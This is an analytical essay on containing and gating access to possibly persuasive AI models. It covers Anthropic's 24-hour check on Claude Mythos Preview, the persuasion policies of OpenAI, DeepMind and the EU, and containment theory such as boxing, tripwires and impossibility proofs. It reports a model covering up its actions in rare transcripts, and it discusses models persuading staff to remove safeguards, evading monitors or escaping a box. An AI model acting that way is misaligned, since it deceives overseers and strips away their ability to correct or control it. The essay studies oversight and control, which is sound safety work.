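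Anthropic gives several reasons for the failure. The automated auditor struggles to imitate very long working sessions, where the worst behaviour occurred. A small testing group also tries the model in fewer situations than a whole company does, and a 24-hour deadline encouraged the team to focus on blatant problems.

Rare behaviour is especially hard to find in a day. Anthropic's later monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. If the rate were exactly one in a million, testers would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one cover-up in 100,000 transcripts, and would need about 3 million transcripts for a 95% chance. Tests that tempt a model to misbehave can find such behaviour sooner, but only if the testers think of the right temptation.

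### How the check differs from a no-contact period

The 24-hour check restricted the model's access to computers much more than its access to people. A system that was dangerous only in conversation could have started trying to persuade the testers immediately. The testers would also have been a poor choice if persuasion had been the concern, because some were security specialists whose judgement the company needs when it decides how to protect its weights.

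Paid raters had probably also seen the model's output before the check began, since Anthropic uses them to improve its models. After the check, employees used versions of the model for six weeks before the company announced a limited release on 7 April. Staff therefore had the longest early exposure, even though they included the people best able to change the model's safeguards.

None of the assessments Anthropic lists measured persuasion. The wider evaluation and the outside testing did cover manipulation, but neither was a condition for letting staff use the model. In the release decision, Anthropic discussed four risks under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles catastrophic dangers. These were known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and the automation of AI research.

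Still, Anthropic could have run most of the check without anyone talking to the model. Of the assessments listed above, only the attempts by security specialists clearly needed a person in the conversation. A developer could postpone those attempts, add a persuasion test with simulated listeners, and show staff only the scores until the other tests were finished. This would add little time compared with six weeks of internal use.

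A longer wait would not solve every problem that Anthropic found. Influence that builds up over months of useful advice would not show up in one day or two weeks of automated tests. The most relevant lesson of the check for persuasion may be that a model can pass and still surprise its developer, so people need protection after they gain access to the model as well as before.

### Later Anthropic models

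Anthropic promised to repeat the check for future models, with practice runs on earlier versions and more tests inside the real coding tools. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on its "pre-internal-deployment review process", which suggests that the company still reviews models before staff use them. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, doesn't mention such a review in its summary or list of contents. That is weak evidence that the company dropped the review, because a routine step may not get its own heading. It is unclear whether Anthropic also held later models back for 24 hours.

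Later system cards include a test related to persuasion. For Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, Anthropic measured how well a model could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version with reduced safety training did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. The test needs no human targets, so a developer could run it during a no-contact period. But a model could organise a campaign well and still write unconvincing messages, so the test does not show how persuasive the model would be in a private conversation with an engineer.

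In September Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. The Anthropic system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. This would be a reason to make the check before internal use stricter, whatever the company thinks about persuasion.

A promise to repeat a check is weaker than a rule that requires one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi quotes complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy. One is that the company's Frontier Compliance Framework, a safety document that supplements its Responsible Scaling Policy, has no binding provisions on internal use. Another is that the third version of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could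 not show that the risks were under control.

Some models never reach the public, and a rule that applied only before a public release would never protect the people who work with them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an internal system called Model 2 that it does not plan to release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's November review of the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, mentions another internal system, Model 4, with abilities similar to those of the released model.

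### OpenAI's rules on persuasion

OpenAI once treated persuasion as one of the main dangers of advanced AI. In December 2023, its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* set out how the company would watch for severe risks in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. Each category had a scale from low to critical.

At the critical level for persuasion, a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. If a model remained at that level after OpenAI added safeguards, the company would not develop it further. If it remained at the high level, one step below, the company could keep working on it but not release it. The rule for the critical level was close to the strict policy because it could have stopped a project before the public encountered the model. But it did not require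 a period without human contact, and OpenAI would have needed a way to tell that a model had reached that level.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of abilities it tracks. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, so no level of persuasive ability triggers its requirements for safeguards or a halt in development. A model that reaches the High threshold in a tracked area needs adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical threshold, it also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

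OpenAI also leaves persuasion out of the framework's Research Categories, which are abilities it studies but does not yet track. The company says it handles persuasion in other ways. It forbids customers to use its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. It also supports technical standards and state laws meant to show where content came from.

The other main replacement is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026), the company reorganised it in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, which means helping users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully follow it. The Model Spec also addresses a model's inclination to manipulate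 people rather than its ability to do so, so it does not specify when the company should keep people away from a model.

Even for the risks OpenAI tracks, the 2025 framework does little to restrict staff contact with models below the Critical threshold. As the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model in internal use. At the High level, OpenAI must have these safeguards in place only before large-scale internal deployment, so a small group of researchers could start using the model earlier.

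OpenAI is changing the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite came after an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), describes plans for better monitoring, alignment and security throughout training but does not mention persuasion.

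By November, the company had introduced a more general system of safety reviews. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test it in isolated environments, then employees use it for practical work, and finally the company releases it externally. The model needs a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. This is the clearest published rule requiring a review before a model passes from researchers to the rest of the staff. The first review could easily include a persuasion test, but OpenAI describes it mainly in terms of alignment, monitoring and containment.

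### Google DeepMind and the European Union

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation in high-stakes situations to its Frontier Safety Framework. Before releasing a model that crosses the threshold, the company must review a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that safeguards have reduced a risk to an acceptable level.

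The duty protects the public more than staff. In the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large internal deployments, but only for thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. Employees could therefore keep using a model that had crossed the manipulation threshold. Because that threshold is exploratory, the company may change the definition or the duty.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must assess their most capable models for four kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation. The code's definition of harmful manipulation covers targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, who could include the head of an AI company or an official who can approve a release.

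Under the code, each company defines its own criteria for acceptable risk, assesses the model against them before putting it on the market, and goes ahead only if the risk is acceptable. The code does not set a level of persuasiveness that would trigger a duty. Assessment is supposed to begin during development, but the duties apply mainly to models that companies offer in Europe, so a company that kept a persuasive model for its own use would have far fewer duties.

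OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows how much freedom this leaves. The company wrote it partly to meet the code, and it supplements the Preparedness Framework. It has three numbered tiers of ability each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI says its approach to this risk is exploratory, and that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

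The document also defines harmful manipulation more narrowly than the code does. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns aimed at public opinion. A model that talks one engineer into removing a safeguard fits better under loss of control, which includes evading a developer's controls. The document covers some internal use for risks of that kind, but its tiers for loss of control describe how well a model works on its own and avoids detection, not how well it persuades people.

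### Why persuasion ranks below cyberattacks and weapons

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI says persuasion does not fit these criteria, but does not go through them one by one.

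The reasons for leaving persuasion out are fairly clear. Propaganda does harm through the choices of many readers, who may ignore it or change their minds, whereas helping someone make a biological weapon contributes directly to mass death. Propaganda is also old, and a society can sometimes correct a false belief. A good test of persuasion needs people, but developers can test a model's knowledge of viruses with questions and its hacking ability on a sealed computer.

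Monitoring after release also has advantages against influence campaigns. A message in favour of a candidate looks the same whether its author is a sincere supporter or a hostile government. The company can recognise a campaign more easily when hundreds of linked accounts ask for similar messages, a pattern that no test before release could show.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes an anonymous AI safety researcher who defended the change on similar grounds. The researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, since the danger is hard to evaluate before release. In the same article, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni called the downgrade a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming.

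The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* is more severe. It calls the inclusion of persuasion one of the best features of the first version, partly because similar frameworks at other companies lacked it, and objects that the second version did not keep it even as a Research Category. The post also argues, mainly about models that copy themselves, that defending only against moves one can describe in detail is a doomed strategy. That is a good argument for studying persuasion but a weaker one for restricting a model, because a company that guarded equally against every danger it could not describe would never release anything.

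OpenAI's criteria also apply differently to different kinds of persuasion. An influence campaign often fails the last criterion because people can correct its effects over time, but persuading a guard to release a dangerous system meets it, since changing the guard's mind afterwards would not undo the release. The framework counts an outcome as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at the same scale or cost, so cheap, continuous, personal persuasion of millions of people could meet the novelty criterion.

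The objection that persuasion risk cannot be measured has become weaker since April 2025. Large experiments with debaters, canvassers and ordinary voters measured persuasive effects precisely, although nobody knows how many points on an opinion scale correspond to a disaster. OpenAI wants tests that closely track the potential for severe harm, and a study about housing policy does not closely track a model's potential to cause such harm by persuading a guard.

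The strongest objection is still that persuading a guard isn't a severe harm in itself, since it harms nobody directly and the damage depends on what the system can do afterwards. But the Research Categories in OpenAI's framework already include abilities that do not cause severe harm themselves but could undermine the safeguards against other dangers. One category covers models that deceive people or sabotage safeguards, and another, on acting independently for long periods, mentions social engineering. A model's ability to persuade the staff who run those safeguards would fit there without any change to the definition of severe harm. OpenAI would then at least have to develop a test for it.

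Monitoring for persuasion only after a model's release is the least satisfactory part of the arrangement for people inside the company, because developers have already been talking to the model for weeks by then.

### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

Developers delayed several important projects in 2026. The reasons they gave concerned cybersecurity, the protection of their models, or safety in general.

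| Developer and date | What it delayed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | General release of Claude Mythos Preview | The model's ability to find and exploit security flaws |
| OpenAI, July | Work by its leading models in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access | The break-in at Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run for longer | The break-in, and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber abilities |
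| OpenAI, by November | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet its safety standards |
| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next leading model | Better protection of weights and higher standards of alignment |

None of the stated reasons was persuasion. The June withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which followed a US government order, was not about persuasion either. A company might have held back a persuasive model without announcing it, but no such case is public.

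In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. The company says that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. A developer with a very persuasive model could also start with a few vetted users, but the comparison is imperfect because defenders can use a hacking tool to fix their programs, while talking to a persuader mainly exposes users to its persuasion.

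Anthropic's later delay is unusual because no model existed yet. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company moved the start of training from November 2026 to January 2027 and reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* adds that the delay may last longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. In the same announcement, Amodei proposed a law requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new leading model or use it internally, under which regulators could block either step. He did not include persuasion in the list of required assessments.

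A developer can take precautions on suspicion alone, as OpenAI did with Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that the model might have critical cyber abilities. It immediately began monitoring all use of the model with tools, and it applied its strictest security rules before it knew whether the suspicion was right. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model met the threshold. More generally, the company says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Withholding a model from people because it might be a superhuman persuader would apply the same caution to persuasion, but OpenAI has no persuasion threshold.

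OpenAI also runs new monitoring, which it estimates adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers. Detectors continuously examine a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. When these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the work. Deciding in advance to stop when in doubt avoids a debate that often delays a stop.

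The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model used tools, and most other settings. Conversations without tools are less certain to be covered, though a model can persuade someone through conversation alone. The company could monitor these conversations too and look for signs of manipulation. It would then have to decide who may read an employee's conversations, a more sensitive decision than who may inspect a program.

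### The gates compared

The table compares these arrangements with a no-contact period. Here, a "gate" is any point where a developer keeps some group away from a model until a condition is met.

| Gate | Who is kept away | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's check on Claude Mythos Preview | Staff outside a small testing group | 24 hours | Research leaders accept the team's recommendation |
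| Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview | Everyone outside the company except selected partners | No fixed period | Nothing for this model; its successor reached the public in June with extra safeguards |
| OpenAI's High threshold | The public | Until safeguards are ready | Company leaders approve the release after advice from an internal safety group |
| OpenAI's staged reviews | First employees outside research, then the public | No fixed period | A safety review at each stage |
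| OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra | The public | No fixed period | The model meets the company's safety standards |
| Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold | The public, if a model crosses it | Until the review is complete | The company accepts the safety case |
| Anthropic's training delay | Everyone, since the model does not exist | At least six weeks | The company is satisfied with its safety work |
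| A no-contact period | Everyone, including researchers | Until automated tests are complete | Results that justify a small study with people |

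## Whether containment can last, and what a delay buys

Isolating a system is worthwhile only if the isolation lasts long enough for people to learn something that changes what happens next. Some critics argue that no containment can be fully reliable, even in principle. Others argue that it only postpones the danger until a less careful developer builds a similar system.

### The proof that no perfect test exists

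*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives a mathematical argument for doubting that containment is reliable. It proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people.

The argument starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general method can answer it. If someone had a perfect halting checker, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will finish and finishes if the checker predicts that it won't. The checker would be wrong about that program, so a perfect checker can't exist.

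The proof about harm goes as follows.

1. Suppose that a perfect harm checker exists. Given any program *R* and any input *D*, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running *R* on *D* will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*, and ask whether *T* finishes when it runs on *I*.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and afterwards runs a routine that certainly harms people.
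4. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if *T* finishes, so it harms people if *T* finishes and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
5. The harm checker's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether *T* finishes.
6. This would work for every *T* and *I*, so the harm checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no perfect harm checker exists.

For example, *T* might check each even number above 2 and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, and mathematicians have been trying to prove or refute it since 1742. A perfect harm checker would have to determine whether the conjecture is true to judge this version of HaltHarm.

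Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program, and that at least one operation available to it harms people. A perfect controller would allow the machine's harmless actions and stop its harmful ones. Such a controller cannot exist, because it would need a procedure that can tell for every program whether it will harm people, and no such procedure is possible. Rice's theorem, a related result, implies that no procedure can tell for every program whether it is superintelligent, so people might not know when such a machine had arrived.

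The Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, went further than the paper. It quotes Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, as saying that the result makes the containment algorithm unusable. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), the first version of the paper, also argued that containment was impossible in principle. The 2021 version makes that claim only about "total containment". It adds that researchers have made progress on similar problems by accepting approximate solutions, and that the best achievable result here would be a test with an arbitrarily small but positive error rate.

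### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not a cautious one that sometimes rejects safe programs. Such a checker could reject HaltHarm simply because it contains a harmful routine. That would be a mistake whenever *T* runs forever, but it would hurt nobody. A checker could also reject any program it hadn't cleared within an hour, which deals with Rahwan's worry about an algorithm that never answers. The most cautious checker would reject every program, which in practice means shutting the system down.

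Cautious tests hold back useful systems, but the earlier worked example allowed for this, and isolation was still the best choice. The impossibility of a perfect test matters more when the possible loss is enormous, because the example then required a detection rate of at least 99.7%. But the theorem sets no minimum error rate, so whether anyone can build a test that good is a practical question.

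*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, argues that developers need to judge only the program they have built, not every possible program. No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers routinely predict what particular programs will do, and they can write programs to be easier to check.

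Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They accept that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as intended, works for restricted programs such as train schedulers. But they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change must take in the state of the world and be able to run any program. CSER answers that a machine could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary programs, because the problems people care about are not arbitrary.

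CSER is right about the logic, but developers have not built today's systems to be easy to check. A language model consists of a huge number of weights that nobody wrote by hand, and an agent that writes and runs its own code comes fairly close to the machine in the theorem. A chatbot without such tools does not, and if the developer limits the length of its replies, it always stops, so the halting problem does not arise.

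Whether a persuasive message will do harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, information that isn't in the program. The theorem takes the harmful routine as given, but a developer worried about persuasion has to work out which sentences are harmful and to whom, and that would be just as difficult if the halting problem were solvable.

The proof also leaves open whether boxes leak. It assumes a perfect one, because HaltHarm has to run *T* without affecting the outside world. It concerns ideal computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could watch a program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier state. This helps little in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

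Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver to show how hard such questions become even for tiny programs. A busy beaver writes as many symbols as possible for a program of its size and then stops. The best five-state program they knew of wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 rival programs were still unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The general problem remains unsolvable, but people solved the instance they cared about by working on it for long enough. A frontier AI model is vastly larger than a five-state program, so this result is encouraging only in principle.

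Yuan (2021) reports that Alfonseca also doubts that anyone could fully control a machine as intelligent as a person, since nobody can control a human being in all circumstances. Banks employ cashiers they cannot fully control. They limit what each cashier can do, count the money and accept some losses. The same approach is reasonable for an AI system as long as no single failure is catastrophic.

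### Safe boxes and useful boxes

Isolating a system so that it produces no output is roughly equivalent to shutting it down, in both safety and usefulness. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that complete isolation forgoes the system's benefits, while any communication with it carries some risk. Even a test result is output, so a developer who isolates a system to study it has already accepted some communication and has to decide how much to allow.

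According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes physical containment, which limits the equipment a system can use, from informational containment, which limits what it can learn and say. Bostrom considers physical containment simple but warns that it may have subtle weaknesses that give developers a false sense of security. Informational containment could go as far as a text terminal that prints only "yes" or "no", but a person would still have to type the questions and read the answers. Bostrom writes that "Human beings are not secure systems", in a line quoted in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, and he thinks that any such interaction compromises the isolation.

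A developer could also limit the system itself, which Bostrom calls stunting. The right limit is hard to set, because a system with too little memory or data is only ordinary software, while one with slightly too much may overcome the handicap. Restricting its data to a narrow subject, such as the chemistry of small proteins, might not work either, because a very intelligent system could infer a great deal from apparently narrow facts. Keeping a language model ignorant of human psychology, the obvious restriction against persuasion, is nearly impossible because the model learns language from human writing, most of which is about people.

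Another of Bostrom's proposals would leave the channel open but reduce the system's reason to misuse it. The developer would build a system whose only goal is to receive a series of secret numbers, or tokens, which people hand over one at a time. The first token gives it 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, and the second gives it 99% of what remains. After two tokens only 0.01% is left, so the system has almost nothing to gain from long-term plans. If misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token and cooperating carries less than 1%, it will cooperate. Bostrom has doubts about this proposal too, because the system might not trust people to keep handing over tokens and might take dangerous precautions to secure them. The developer would also need a reliable way to give a system this goal, and anyone who could control a system's goals that precisely might be able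 to use that ability better.

*Thinking inside the box* finds considerable difficulties even with an oracle. According to *AI boxing*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, the central difficulty is describing a channel that the system cannot use to manipulate people.

There may be no way to get useful answers from a contained system without some risk that it manipulates the people who read them, but some kinds of answer offer much more benefit for the same risk. The trade-off is easiest when people or simple programs can check an answer without trusting its source, as with a formal proof. It is hardest for advice on politics, management or the system's own safety, because anyone able to check that advice would have little need for it.

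### A tool for testing

Few writers on containment expect it to last. Bloom and Multicore, in *AI Boxing (Containment)*, say that long-term containment of a system with general human abilities is not regarded as likely. Babcock and colleagues quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge making a similar point, but reply that containment only has to last through testing.

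A box too unreliable to hold a system permanently could still be good enough for a two-week test. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the box has a 1% chance of failing each month. The chance of a failure is then about 0.5% over two weeks, 11% over a year and 70% over ten years. The real monthly risk would probably rise over time, since people grow careless and the system learns more about them, which is another reason to keep the test short.

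Bostrom would not expect containment of the most extreme systems to last even a fortnight. Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015) quotes him as saying that limits on a system could be useful in the early stages, but that nobody can expect to keep a superintelligent genie in its bottle "forever, or even for a short time". The two views are compatible if they concern different systems. A short test makes sense for a model that may be somewhat better than the best human persuaders. If the developer suspects that a model is far better than that, the test itself is too dangerous, and the developer should leave the system switched off.

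The box is likely to have flaws, judging by ordinary software. Babcock and colleagues looked at the major products for isolating programs in 2017 and found that critical flaws had come to light in every one within the previous two years. Disconnecting the computer from the internet does not solve this, because a system could still interfere with the tests or the monitoring. They therefore recommend several barriers of different kinds, so that one flaw does not defeat all of them, and internal boundaries that stop the system from learning which alarms are in place.

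Bostrom calls such alarms tripwires. An ability tripwire, for example, would shut the system down if its score on a persuasion test rose above a set level. He thinks tripwires are useful during development, but that a very advanced system might get past them.

### What the time is for

Postponing a catastrophe by a year has some value even if nothing else changes, because everyone lives another year. But the main reason to delay is that people can use the extra time. *Superintelligence 13*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, raises the objection that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a dangerous system until somebody less careful builds one without restrictions. In this respect they resemble a slowdown in AI research, which helps in the short term while people look for something better.

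Babcock and colleagues have two improvements in mind, value learning and corrigibility. Value learning means programming a system to learn what people value and to promote it. Corrigibility is a disposition to help people find and fix the system's faults, or at least not to resist their efforts. Developers could also improve the box and the tests, or use the time to reach an agreement with competitors.

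Each of these can take months of work and produce little, so a developer should say in advance what would count as progress. The table gives some possibilities.

| Use of the time | Evidence that it achieved something |
|---|---|
| Better persuasion tests | A separate team finds that the tests catch more of the models that it trained to be strong persuaders |
| A stronger box | Independent attackers find fewer serious flaws in each round |
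| Corrigibility | The system accepts corrections even when researchers suppress its evaluation awareness |
| Value learning | It makes choices people endorse in situations its training did not cover |
| Agreement with competitors | Each company lets outsiders check that it is keeping its promises |

The first row is the easiest to quantify. In the earlier example, raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% doubled the value of isolation. If the tests don't improve during a delay, the part of the delay meant for improving them has achieved nothing.

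Evidence about whether a containment system is secure also takes time to accumulate. Babcock and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's saying that anyone can invent a security system that they cannot break themselves. They think confidence has to come from years of review by independent experts, so they wanted the work to begin long before anyone needed it. A two-week no-contact period cannot replace that review. It can give a developer time to apply existing tests, but little time to invent new ones.

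A contained system might help with the work. *Superintelligence 13* suggests that the objection about stalling may be too pessimistic, because a controlled system could be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared people's goals, or could at least help them reach a more stable situation. This is plausible for tasks with checkable answers, such as finding flaws in the software that contains older models. Asking a suspected persuader for a strategy on persuasion risk would be unwise, because people would be reading the kind of argument they had isolated it to avoid.

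### When a rival will go ahead anyway

The presence of competitors seems to change the arithmetic. In the earlier worked example, immediate contact had a benefit of 5 and an expected loss of 10, so the developer was better off holding back. Now suppose that in 60% of the cases where the developer's system would cause the loss, a rival's system would cause the same loss anyway. The developer's own decision matters only in the other 40%, so contact adds an expected loss of just

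(1 − 0.60) × 10 = 4.

That is less than the benefit of 5, so restraint no longer seems to pay. The break-even point is 50%.

This argument rests on the strong assumption that the two systems' risks are closely related. In the example, contact had only a one in 1,000 chance of leading to the loss. If a rival's system had the same chance and the two risks were unrelated, the rival would cause the loss anyway in only 0.1% of cases, and the developer's own contact would add 9.99. A figure of 60% makes sense only if the rival takes no more care and the systems are dangerous for the same reason, so that if one goes wrong the other probably will too. That may be true of companies that train similar models on similar data, but people who say that "someone else will do it anyway" seldom show that someone else would fail in the same way.

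Even if the assumption holds, every developer can reason this way, and together they do badly. Suppose there are two developers. Each gets the benefit only from its own system, but both bear the loss from either system. If both go ahead, the total expected loss is 10 from one system plus 4 from the other, or 14. The first developer's results are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
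|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 0 | −10 |
| Developer goes ahead | −5 | −9 |

A developer does slightly better by going ahead if its rival is certain to do so, but much better by holding back if the rival holds back too. Both therefore prefer mutual restraint, and neither has a reason to break it as long as it trusts the other to hold back. Going ahead is the better choice only if the developer is more than about 83% sure that the rival will.

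Restraint may also influence the rival. If the rival would otherwise go ahead, but the developer's restraint had a 25% chance of persuading it to hold back too, the value of holding back would rise from −10 to −7.5, which is better than −9. Any chance above 10% would be enough. A leading company may well have that much influence, particularly if it publishes its reasons, but a small company that nobody is watching may have none.

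The figures leave out the advantage of being alone in the market. If a developer could gain 11 instead of 5 when its rival held back, going ahead alone would be worth 11 − 10 = 1, and each company would be tempted to cheat. An agreement would then need inspections and penalties, not just trust. More competitors also make it more likely that someone goes ahead. If five rivals each have an independent 30% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 83%.

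A political scientist who commented on *Superintelligence 13* complained that writers on the subject keep saying "we", as if a single group were making the decision. The comment points out that politics always includes a "them", and that even within one country several security agencies may compete for money and keep secrets from each other. This is a good objection to plans that depend on everyone being equally careful. It also makes an agreement on contact look difficult, because outsiders can count the chips in a data centre more easily than they can find out whether a few engineers have talked to a new model.

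### The calls to slow down in 2026

The heads of AI companies have been torn between caution and competition. In January 2026, Semafor reported on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought that world-transforming AI could be two years away. He argued that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He supported limits on chip exports to China, which would slow a rival and give democracies more time for caution.

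In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that governments move slowly compared with AI. In four years, he writes, AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If he is right, delay also gives institutions time to act, though a six-week pause would help little if a government needs five years to pass a law.

By September, Amodei was calling for a slower pace. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed about the pace and promised to match that commitment. This is some evidence that one company's restraint can change what another does, although accepting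 evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Evaluators inside a company could make an agreement on contact more practical, because they could see who had access to a new model and when the first conversation took place, neither of which outsiders could verify. They would need to stay away from the model themselves, or they would be open to the same influence as the staff.

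The law that Amodei proposed in November would let regulators block training or internal use of a new leading model. It does more to solve the problem of rivals, because it would bind competitors that didn't want to cooperate, at least within the country that passed it. It would not directly restrain developers abroad, whom Amodei gave in January as his reason for moving fast.

None of these proposals was mainly about persuasion. A general slowdown would still help with that problem if researchers used the time to develop better tests. But companies could also train models more slowly and still let staff talk to each one as early as before, which would leave the problem unchanged.

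### Not building, and learning by contact

Some people conclude that nobody should build such systems. Alfonseca and colleagues quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who co-wrote the containment guidelines, as saying that an AI should never leave its box "regardless of circumstances". If he is right, and if any channel that makes the AI useful also partly releases it, there seems to be little reason to build one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes worldwide limits on training, which would deal with the danger before there was a system to contain.

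Not building the system avoids the weaknesses of boxes, tests and guards. Rivals may still build one, and this problem arises earlier than it would with containment, although a very large training run is easier to detect than a conversation. Not building also gives up more of the potential benefits than the other options do. The case for it is therefore strongest for systems that might control people or escape no matter what their makers do, and weak for a model slightly more convincing than a champion debater. A ban on large training runs would not stop someone from making a small model more persuasive.

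Other writers expect people to learn more from using AI than from locking it away. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who regards control as an engineering problem. He argues that if AI systems make decisions people dislike, people will change the algorithms, as they do with other machines. It also describes the view of the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that bringing AI systems under the laws and institutions that keep peace among people matters more than giving them the right values. He argues that people trust their neighbours because of those institutions, not because they are sure they share the same values.

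Kelly supported his view by saying that AI systems had not yet made a decision their creators regretted. The incidents of 2026 have made that remark out of date, but they also partly support his conclusion. Anthropic's 24-hour check missed the worst behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview, which staff discovered over weeks of use. People may also learn to resist an AI's persuasion through contact with it, as the quiz takers did when they grew warier of Claude.

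Learning by contact works when mistakes are visible and people can correct them. The incidents at Anthropic left traces, such as published files and interrupted work, so people could notice them and complain. But if a system persuades an engineer to trust it too much, the engineer may not notice, and may also be the person who decides whether anything needs correcting. Institutions have the same weakness if the system advises the people who run them.

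How much contact to allow at first therefore depends on how bad the first mistake could be. If the worst likely result is that some volunteers change their minds on a minor issue, such as a new roundabout, researchers will learn more from a few days of automated tests and an early human study than from months of isolation. But if the worst likely result is the release of a system that nobody can withdraw, they may not get a second attempt in which to apply what they learned.
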